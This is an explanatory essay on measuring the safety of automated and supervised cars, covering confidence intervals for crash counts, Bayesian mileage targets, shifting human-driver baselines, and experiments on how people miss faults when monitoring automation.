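Many fleets have only a few failures. Suppose supervised cars have four serious crashes in 20 million miles. The observed rate is 0.2 per million miles, but the same fleet might by chance have had two crashes, or seven. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* crashes is then e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!, where *m* is the long-run average number of crashes for that distance.

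The 95% interval contains every average that is reasonably compatible with four crashes. At an average of 1.09, four or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, so this is the lower limit. At an average of 10.24, four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, so this is the upper limit. Dividing by 20 million miles gives a range of 0.05 to 0.51 crashes per million miles. (In a spreadsheet, the limits are half the 2.5% point of a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom and half the 97.5% point of one with 2*k* + 2.)

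The square-root shortcut would have given a range of 0.1 to 7.9 crashes, making the fleet look safer than the evidence supports. Kalra and Paddock reserve the shortcut for counts above 30.

| Failures counted | 95% interval for the long-run average | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
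| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 here, instead of 3, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end.

These intervals are too narrow if failures come in clusters, as when one snowstorm causes ten crashes. Driverless Future criticises RAND for counting deaths rather than fatal crashes, because a single crash can kill several people. The correction is sound, but it changes little, since the failure-free distance becomes 291 million miles on 2015 figures.

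### Starting from a prior belief

RAND's calculation leaves out what the engineers knew before the first mile was driven. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as miles accumulate. But when there are few failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who chooses a prior for convenience may add unjustified optimism.

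Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) address this problem with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The assessor only has to state an engineering goal for the failure rate, their confidence before road testing that the car meets it, and a lower limit that no car's failure rate could go below, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these statements, so the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test and returns that confidence. If the result is 95%, every other prior that fits the assessor's statements gives at least 95%.

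In their example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the company wants to show that it is at least as safe as them. If no one dies in testing, the worst prior puts the car either exactly at the goal or just above the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The general formula for a test with no failures is

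*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence, *p* is the rate to rule out and ε is the goal.

This gives RAND's 275 million miles if the assessor's prior confidence is about 50%, and zero if it is 95%, because the assessor was then confident enough before any driving. The reduction in miles is therefore justified only as far as the evidence supports the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that evidence from simulations and from checks on simple backup systems that can stop the car without machine learning. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from automated cars.

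The method also becomes demanding after a death. Even the assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while an assessor with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, needs 1.15 billion. No number of miles lets the first assessor claim a rate below the engineering goal, because that assessor stated no belief about how far below it the rate might be. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a robot that inspects offshore rigs and is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, 90% prior confidence cuts the required failure-free distance from about 3,000 miles to under 1,000.

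### What an update does to earlier miles

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same while the miles add up. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update and every change in driving conditions potentially invalidates earlier experience. A fatal crash can have the same effect, because the company may have to redesign the car.

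On the strictest view, the count of miles restarts with each software update. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a week and gets new software every week, no version reaches 275 million miles, even though the fleet drives over 5 billion in a year. That seems too strict for an update that changes the map display, but about right for one that replaces the network that steers the car. A company that wants to count miles driven on earlier software should have to show why they still apply after the change.

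It takes many miles to tell from crash counts whether a software update did harm. Suppose the fleet with four crashes in 20 million miles is updated and has eight in the next 20 million. The crash rate appears to have doubled, but even if the update changed nothing, at least eight of the twelve crashes would come after it 19% of the time.

Driverless Future presents updates more favorably, because a company can remove a defect from every car at once, or ground the whole fleet. If each failure leads to a fix, the failure rate should tend to fall. Zhao and colleagues tested ways of extrapolating such a trend on 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The best estimate of the distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They think these forecasts are useful for planning tests but can't support a safety claim, since the latest update may have broken the trend and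 the forecast won't reflect that until the next failure.

In supervised cars, an update may also change how closely drivers watch, so earlier measurements of *q* can go out of date along with those of *a*.

### Which human drivers, and whose risk

The death rate a car must match to be as safe as a human driver changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the US rate per 100 million miles at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A car with a constant rate of 1.2 would have been worse than human drivers in 2014, better in 2021 and worse in 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, which raises the required failure-free distance to 294 million miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, puts the rate for the same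 six months at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

Location matters even more. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi, so showing that a system is as safe as local drivers would take 611 million failure-free miles in Massachusetts and 187 million in Mississippi. (Alaska had the lowest rate, 0.38, but that represents five deaths.) Road type matters too. Interstates carry about a quarter of US traffic but have only 12% of fatal accidents, according to Driverless Future. A company that tested only on interstates could look twice as safe as the average driver without being any safer than people on the same roads. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose flattering baselines of this kind.

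He also argues that an overall rate can hide what he calls "risk hot-spots", including risk that moves from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and automated cars driving the same miles would kill 40 in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths would fall by 20% even though pedestrian deaths doubled. To detect this, analysts have to test the pedestrian rate separately. Pedestrians are a fifth of the people human drivers kill in this example, so ruling out an increase in pedestrian deaths takes five times as many failure-free miles as ruling out an increase in total deaths.

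### Customer fleets and supervised miles

RAND's distances looked impossible in 2016 because Kalra and Paddock imagined a company testing 100 cars before selling any. Customers now do the driving. According to the news site Teslarati, Tesla owners drove about 6 million miles on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2021, 4.25 billion in 2025 and another billion in the first 50 days of 2026. At 20 million miles a day, they cover 275 million in two weeks and 11 billion in about 18 months. (The exposure itself is less certain than it looks. Tesla's *Article 39* page gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025, less than half of Teslarati's figure.)

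This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can gather enough miles, although the evidence comes after the product is on the road. It also requires an accurate count of crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of ordinary crashes go unreported, so a fleet could appear safer because its count is incomplete.

But a driver was supervising for all of these miles, which totaled more than 10 billion by May 2026 according to the car-news site Carscoops. They therefore measure *f* and not *a*, because a fault that the driver corrects does not cause a crash.

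*a* can be much higher than *f*. Suppose a supervised fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, which shows that *f* is probably below 1.09 per 100 million miles. If drivers miss 1% of the faults that would otherwise kill someone, *a* could be 100 times as high, or about one such fault every 920,000 miles. If they miss 10%, it could be one every 9.2 million miles. A company that removed the drivers because of this record might see deaths rise well above the human rate. More supervised miles would give a better estimate of *f* but wouldn't show what *q* is.

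Counting the faults directly would take fewer miles, because faults are more common than deaths. At one fault every 920,000 miles, 96 faults would take about 88 million miles. Deciding which interventions prevented a death is still difficult. Robotaxis that drive with nobody ready to take over avoid that problem, because their uncorrected faults show up as crashes.

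## Experiments on people monitoring automation

Experimenters can measure *q* directly because they plant the faults themselves. If they plant 20 faults and the participants miss 5, *q* is 25% for those people on that task.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his first results in 1948.

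Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes an experiment in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. When participants took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour, their performance recovered fully.

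Mackworth also tried to make people care more. Some participants had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and they were urged to try harder. Others had a second display, on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. Shalev concludes that people cannot keep up their performance over long periods. The telephone result suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, since the same people could do better after an hour if something interrupted them.

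Later experiments found that the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. Relieving safety monitors every two hours would therefore prevent little of it.

Observers can miss many signals even before their performance declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, redraws results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, observers missed about 15% of signals at the start and 25% by the end. In the other two, they missed about 30% at the start and nearly half by the end.

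How much people miss depends heavily on the signal. They detect sounds better than sights, partly because they can't look away from a sound, and they detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. They do worse when they don't know when or where a signal will appear. A driver can feel a car brake for no reason, but when the car fails to register a stopped lorry, the only sign is that it doesn't react.

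### Why people report fewer signals

An observer might miss more signals because the signals have become harder to tell from everything else, or because the observer now wants stronger evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory. In this theory, the observer receives some amount of evidence at each moment, which varies by chance but is higher on average when there is a signal. The observer reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations.

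The two explanations predict different numbers of false alarms. In the hypothetical example below, an observer starts with a *d′* of 3 and a threshold halfway between the two averages. Each of three changes raises the miss rate by the same amount.

| What changes during the watch | Signals missed | False alarms, per non-signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% | 7% |
| Signals stand out less (*d′* falls to 2) | 31% | 7% |
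| The observer wants more evidence | 31% | 0.6% |
| The observer's mind is elsewhere 26% of the time | 31% | 5% |

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether observers become stricter about reporting signals over time or become less able to detect them (a loss of sensitivity). That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of events that were signals from 2% to 36% and found no loss of sensitivity over time. A common compromise held that people become stricter whether events come slowly or fast, but lose sensitivity only when they come fast.

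The Dalhousie review questions the second half of this compromise. Many experiments produced so few false alarms that their estimates of sensitivity are unreliable, and lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity. In the last row of the table, an analyst who assumed that the observer was always watching would calculate a *d′* of about 2.2 and a slightly stricter threshold, even though the observer's sensitivity and threshold had not changed.

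For a supervised car, the distinction affects what a company can do about missed faults. If drivers have become too strict, the company can encourage them to intervene when in doubt. That lowers *q* but raises *h*, because drivers also brake needlessly more often. If their minds wander, encouragement won't help much, but breaks or interruptions might.

When signals are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, even at the start of a task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags for weapons. People missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about 1 in 100 did. At those rates, they would miss 35, 16 and 3 targets per 1,000 images. The total falls because targets become 50 times rarer while the miss rate rises only about fourfold. These results fit Koopman's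 weaker claim, that supervision gets worse as faults become rarer, but don't support his stronger claim, that the total number of failures can rise.

### Separating complacency from workload

In the clock test, people had one task and no automation to rely on. Pilots and drivers usually have other tasks, and may miss a fault because they trust the automation or because they are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh designed a 1993 experiment to separate these two causes. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the automation failed to correct.

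The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability for others. Both groups had the same manual tasks, so workload could not explain a difference between them. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives detection rates of 33% for constant reliability and 82% for variable reliability, so *q* was 67% and 18%, respectively.

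In a second experiment the participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability had been steady or variable. This rules out the explanation that the failures were too hard to see. It also shows that participants became complacent in this task only when other work competed for their attention.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots, who trained with the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes. High, constant reliability again increased complacency.

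The automation in these experiments still failed many times in a session. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once, either early or late in a session. Most participants caught the failure when monitoring the engine was their only task, but only about half did when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Fewer caught a late failure than an early one. The difference between single and multiple tasks shows the effect of workload, and the difference between early and late failures shows the effect of time, since the tasks stayed the same.

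*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested automation closer in reliability to real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, including a single automation failure over three sessions. Their detection got worse as reliability rose and as they gained experience with the system. It also depended heavily on how hard the displays were to monitor. The manual flying stayed the same as reliability changed, so a busier cockpit did not explain the effect of reliability.

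Trust rose with reliability while monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on similar experiments, also reports that people with more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall. This correlation would appear even if trust did not cause the misses, because people who see a machine work perfectly for an hour have reason both to trust it and to look at it less.

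A newer experiment tested whether people notice when a machine becomes less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues reported in 2026. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid began at 75% or 90% reliability, then either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the drop was small or absent, people were less likely to report a problem if the aid had started at 90%. Over longer runs, it also took a larger drop for half of them to report one.

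This is statistically odd, because the same loss is easier to distinguish from chance in the better aid. Over 100 trials, a five-point loss raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15 for the better aid and from 25 to 30 for the worse one, and the number of errors varies less when errors are rare. However, reports from people with the better aid rose more steeply as the loss grew, which suggests that they wanted more evidence before they complained. A gradual fault in a very reliable machine may therefore go unreported for some time, as when a software update makes a good car slightly worse.

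### Missed faults and bad advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that measured both forms of automation bias, omission errors and commission errors. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if they did not respond. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

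The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The 3% figure makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were, because pressing any button counted as noticing. On the 88 events where only the right button counted, they got 82% right. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

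The aid still raised the average number of correct responses, from 83.7 among students without it to 88.7 among those with it. On the other 88 events, where the aid was right, it raised correct responses from 72 to 83. An employer who looked only at the total would be right to buy the aid, even though its users missed faults, including silent ones they would nearly always have caught without it.

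The same figures also show how much the human added. The students scored 88.7, while someone who only pressed whatever the aid suggested would have scored 88. The students corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 faults, but they also got 5 events wrong when the aid's advice was correct. In the notation of the formula, *a* was 12 per 100 events, *q* was 53% and *h* was 5, so *f* was 12 × 0.53 + 5, or about 11.3, compared with 12 without a supervisor's corrections or mistakes.

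That comparison is somewhat unfair to the students, because the aid could only advise and a person had to press the buttons, so *h* here includes slow or clumsy presses. But it shows how a supervisor can catch nearly half of a machine's faults and leave the failure rate almost unchanged.

Professionals made similar errors. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave 25 airline pilots a simulated flight in which the automation sometimes failed without an alert. The pilots missed about 55% of those failures. They also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although other instruments showed nothing wrong.

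In an experiment also covered in Skitka's NASA report, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its bad advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss events. Both crew members relied on the same aid, so their misses were probably not independent.

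A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that automation failures were most likely to harm performance when the system chose what to do, rather than only presenting or analysing information. A display that highlights a cyclist leaves the driver to decide whether to brake, but a Level 2 car also makes that decision, which puts it in the riskier group.

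### Drivers who watched and still crashed

In a test-track study by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues (2018), 76 people drove a car with automation that seemed to handle everything. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, which the automation didn't avoid. Of the drivers, 21 hit the obstacle, so *q* for this fault was 28%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%.

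The drivers who crashed had mostly been looking at the obstacle, and most had their hands on the wheel. The car's reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road, and the experimenters had told drivers about the system's limits and that they were responsible for supervising it. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not realise in time that they had to act.

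These drivers completed the first of the four stages (noticing, understanding, deciding and acting) but failed at a later one. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would have recorded them as attentive, so a manufacturer can't treat eyes on the road as proof that *q* is low.

The study measured drivers' responses to one demanding fault, and *q* might have been much lower if the car had drifted slowly out of its lane. Some drivers may also have assumed that the experiment's organisers would not let them hit anything hard. They would have behaved much like drivers who relied on the car, so the crash count cannot distinguish the two groups.

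Other experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, the average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, though the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

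The average takeover time isn't enough to calculate *q*, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. For example, suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and have a long tail of slow responses (a lognormal distribution). About 20% of drivers will be too late if they have 4 seconds, and about 4% if they have 6. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation, so a distraction that adds a second to the average may delay the slowest drivers by more than a second.

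In most of these studies, the car also prompted the driver to take over. That suits Level 3, but a Level 2 car may fail without any prompt, so the driver first has to notice the failure. Many takeover studies don't measure how long that takes, so short takeover times are weak evidence about *q* for silent faults.

### Whether complacency is a mistake

Calling these supervisors complacent implies that they should have checked more often. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected in the early 2000s that a missed fault can't prove they checked too little. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs, even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often a good supervisor should check the machine and then show that people checked less often than that.

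An operator watching for a fault that is visible for 30 seconds before it does damage will catch every such fault by checking every 10 seconds, but only half of them by checking once a minute. If the machine has one fault per 100 hours, checking every 10 seconds takes 60,000 extra checks for each additional fault caught. That may be worthwhile if the fault would kill somebody, but it is a poor use of attention if the fault would only scratch a phone screen.

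Signal detection theory leads to the same conclusion without any wandering attention. An observer who wants to minimise total cost should report a signal when the evidence favours it by more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *p* is the chance of a fault at any given check. As faults become rarer, this threshold rises. The table starts with the earlier observer, whose *d′* is 3 and who misses 7% of faults, and assumes that the observer keeps the same eyesight and follows the rule exactly.

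| Faults, relative to the start | Miss probability *q* | Missed faults, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1 |
| 1/10 | 23% | 0.35 |
| 1/100 | 51% | 0.08 |

An ideal observer can thus miss half of all faults without being careless. In this example, a machine that is 100 times better leads to only 13 times fewer missed faults, though the pair does get safer at each step. *Vigilance and Target Detection* considers a similar explanation for the vigilance decrement, that people may become stricter about reporting signals during a watch because they learn how rare the signals are.

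Parasuraman's experiments partly fit this account. People checked the automation well when watching the gauges was their only task, but when checking took time away from flying, they did less of it if the automation's reliability had stayed constant.

Skitka's results fit less well. The students with the aid thought it caught 81% of events, but it caught 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain the faults they missed. Watching the gauges less also brought them no measured benefit, since they followed the moving target no better than students without an aid and found the work just as hard. Their behavior looks more like a habit of waiting for prompts than a careful division of attention.

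Bahner, Hüper and Manzey took up Moray's challenge in 2008 by setting a standard in advance. Their participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and the experimenters knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants checked fewer readings than they needed to. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training checked more, but still not all of them. The standard is clear, but a defender of Moray could reply that verifying every diagnosis is too much checking for a reliable aid.

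Both sides have a point, because whether checking rarely is "rational" depends on whose interests count. It spares a driver boredom and effort, and can make sense to one who has never seen a fault and wants to answer a message, but a missed fault may harm the pedestrian ahead. Calling the behaviour rational or irrational doesn't change the failure rate *f*, so the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If supervisors respond sensibly to the faults they see, telling them to try harder won't change much, but letting them practise on frequent simulated faults may. Vigilance research offers some evidence for this, since people who trained with frequent signals went on to detect more, even when signals later became rare.

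### How laboratory values differ from those in service

Faults are far more common in the laboratory. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, about once every five and a half minutes. A car with one fault per 10,000 miles, driven at 40 miles an hour, has one every 250 hours, about 2,700 times less often. People miss more of what they seldom see, so laboratory values of *q* are too low for such a car. The size of the error is unknown, because neither Wolfe's images nor Bailey and Scerbo's displays came close to one fault every 250 hours, and extending their curves that far would be guesswork.

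Short sessions also tend to make *q* too low, mainly because they leave out the effects of months of uneventful use. Many experiments are long enough to capture the decline within a single watch, which is mostly over after half an hour. But Bailey and Scerbo saw monitoring get worse over only three sessions, and participants in a one-day experiment don't have time to form the habits of someone who has commuted with the same software for a year. Experience can also help, since a regular user may learn that the car handles one particular junction badly and take over there every time. Evidence from the road is therefore needed to establish what drivers do in their own cars.

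Participants know they are being observed, and many suspect that an experiment on automation will include a failure. They are therefore more alert than they would be at work, which again makes *q* too low. The same applies to participants who have already seen a failure in the session, since Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster after an earlier takeover. The first failure is therefore the most informative, and averaging it with nine later ones hides its result.

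The lack of real danger probably has the opposite effect. Laboratory miss rates may be too high for frightening faults, because a student who misses a gauge doesn't risk death as a driver who misses a lorry does. This effect has limits, since the wartime radar observers had plenty at stake and still missed submarines. Danger can only motivate people who have noticed it or expect it, and a driver whose car has behaved perfectly all year may feel no more at risk than a student in an experiment.

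Compulsory side tasks also raise *q*. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants had to steer and manage fuel continuously, whereas a Level 2 driver's only duty is to watch the road. The laboratory value is too high for a driver who only watches the road. For a driver who picks up a phone, it could be too high or too low, depending on how absorbing the phone is. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice did not remove complacency, so using students instead of professionals may not have exaggerated *q*.

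There is no way to calculate how far these biases cancel out, so a figure such as 28% or 67% should not go straight into *f* = *a* × *q* + *h* for a real fleet. Comparisons within one experiment are safer to carry over because the groups share the same short session and lack of danger. Such comparisons can still show that steadier automation, or a longer watch, makes people miss more.

Experiments with a single failure come closest to real service, but each participant provides only one result. Measuring a *q* of 5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 people. Testing whether total failures rise as a machine improves would require a group of that size at each of several fault rates, with every participant using the system long enough to get used to it.

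## Drivers' attention in everyday use

To study how drivers behave once they are used to automation, researchers lend them camera-equipped cars for several weeks or put cameras in their own cars. The recordings show where drivers look and what they do with their hands. Researchers can rarely use them to estimate *q*, because few dangerous faults occur in a few thousand miles of driving.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

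The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, ran the most detailed of these trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes how 29 commuters in the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Participants had about 90 minutes of training, and the researchers then told them to drive the car as they would their own.

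Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A (10 people) drove before either update. Group B (10 people) drove after the first update, which kept the steering active in more places, such as curves. Group C (9 people) drove after the second, which made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. Unlike the other drivers, Group C's members had to drive at least 100 miles a week on highways. Their training stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training stressed its limits.

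Analysts then watched the video and noted every "visual-manual" activity that lasted at least half a second. These included handling a phone, pressing buttons on the console or steering wheel, eating, grooming and reading. The analysts separately noted when drivers had both hands off the wheel. The analysis covered only highway driving above 25 miles an hour, which came to 139 hours and about 8,600 miles.

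| Group and fortnight | Time on visual-manual activities, driving manually | Same, with Pilot Assist | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17 to 1.51) | 1.6 |
| A, second | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.76) | 1.0 |
| B, first | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.70) | 2.4 |
| B, second | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45) | 0.6 |
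| C, first | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10 to 4.58) | 18.0 |
| C, second | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59) | 7.9 |

The odds are the time spent on these activities divided by the time not spent on them. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds were twice as high with Pilot Assist as without it. An interval that includes 1 means that the difference could be due to chance.

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and then relaxed. With Pilot Assist on, their odds of distraction were 3.3 and 4.4 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, though the interval for group A just includes 1. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, suggests that people who drive a lot on highways, where the system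 works well, may adapt to it sooner.

Hands-free driving changed more in relative terms. In the second fortnight, group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. Group C's were 11 times as high in the first fortnight and 8 times as high in the second. Drivers in group B almost never took both hands off the wheel.

Some of these ratios are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. Group A's seventeenfold increase comes from less than four minutes of hands-free driving. Coding errors have a large effect in samples this small. IIHS had to recode all the Volvo footage after publishing an earlier analysis of group A, according to a correction to its *Drivers let their focus slip as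 they get used to partial automation* (2020).

Over the whole month, with each fortnight weighted by its hours, only group C was distracted more often with Pilot Assist (32% of the time) than without it (17%). Group A was distracted 11% of the time with it and 14% without, and group B 11% and 12%. IIHS wrote in its news release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the second fortnight.

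Group C therefore provides the best evidence that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when the car steers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the automation caused. Drivers chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat breakfast, for example. They may also have used it mainly on easy stretches of road, where they would have been less attentive anyway.

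"Distracted" also includes pressing a button on the steering wheel, even to adjust the automation, and holding a phone without looking at it. Group C's drivers typed on or otherwise manipulated a phone for less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist.

### Where Tesla drivers look

Another group of MIT researchers, Morando, Gershon and colleagues, coded drivers' glances around 290 occasions when they turned Autopilot off on a highway without any emergency (*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, 2021). With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and didn't compensate by looking at the road for longer in between. They also made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. They most often looked down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two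 seconds. NHTSA and a carmakers' association both treat two seconds as the longest acceptable glance at an in-car display, according to *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026).

*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners by the same team, found that glances down and to the centre of the dashboard increased as soon as drivers turned Autopilot on, and that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers looked away for longer when automation was active than when it was available but switched off. That comparison is fairer than one with all manual driving because it excludes roads where the automation wouldn't work.

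The effect of these glances on *q* depends on the length of each glance as well as their total duration. Suppose a driver looks away a quarter of the time and must see a fault within one second to correct it. If each glance away lasts one second, the driver always looks back in time. If each lasts two seconds, the driver looks back too late to correct faults that begin in the first second of a glance, which is one second in every eight, so *q* is at least 12.5%. With four-second glances, *q* is at least 19%.

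Most glances away from the road do no harm because nothing happens during them. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. That figure doesn't apply directly to a car that steers itself, because the car stays in its lane while the driver picks up a sandwich. This makes the glance safer, unless the automation fails at that moment. Reagan and colleagues concede that the same activity should be safer with the automation's support, all else equal, though nobody has demonstrated this. Crash data are needed to determine whether the support outweighs the extra distraction.

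Drivers can look at the road without understanding what is happening there. Most of the drivers who hit an obstacle in Victor's test-track experiment had been looking at it.

### A study in which nobody missed anything

Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They found 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. Several people judged each situation until they agreed, and in every case they concluded that the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. The researchers called this "functional vigilance".

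*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly smaller total of 8,682 situations. The driver acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of them and responded promptly to it in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were "other". None of the responses was slow or missing.

The main weakness of this result is that the researchers started from disengagements. If a car drifts over a lane line and recovers by itself while the driver is reading a message, the incident never enters the sample because nobody took over. A missed fault could enter only if a late takeover or a crash followed. The lack of crashes isn't surprising. By Rei's figures, the cars covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, and at the US rate for reported crashes, ordinary drivers would average only 0.2 crashes over that distance.

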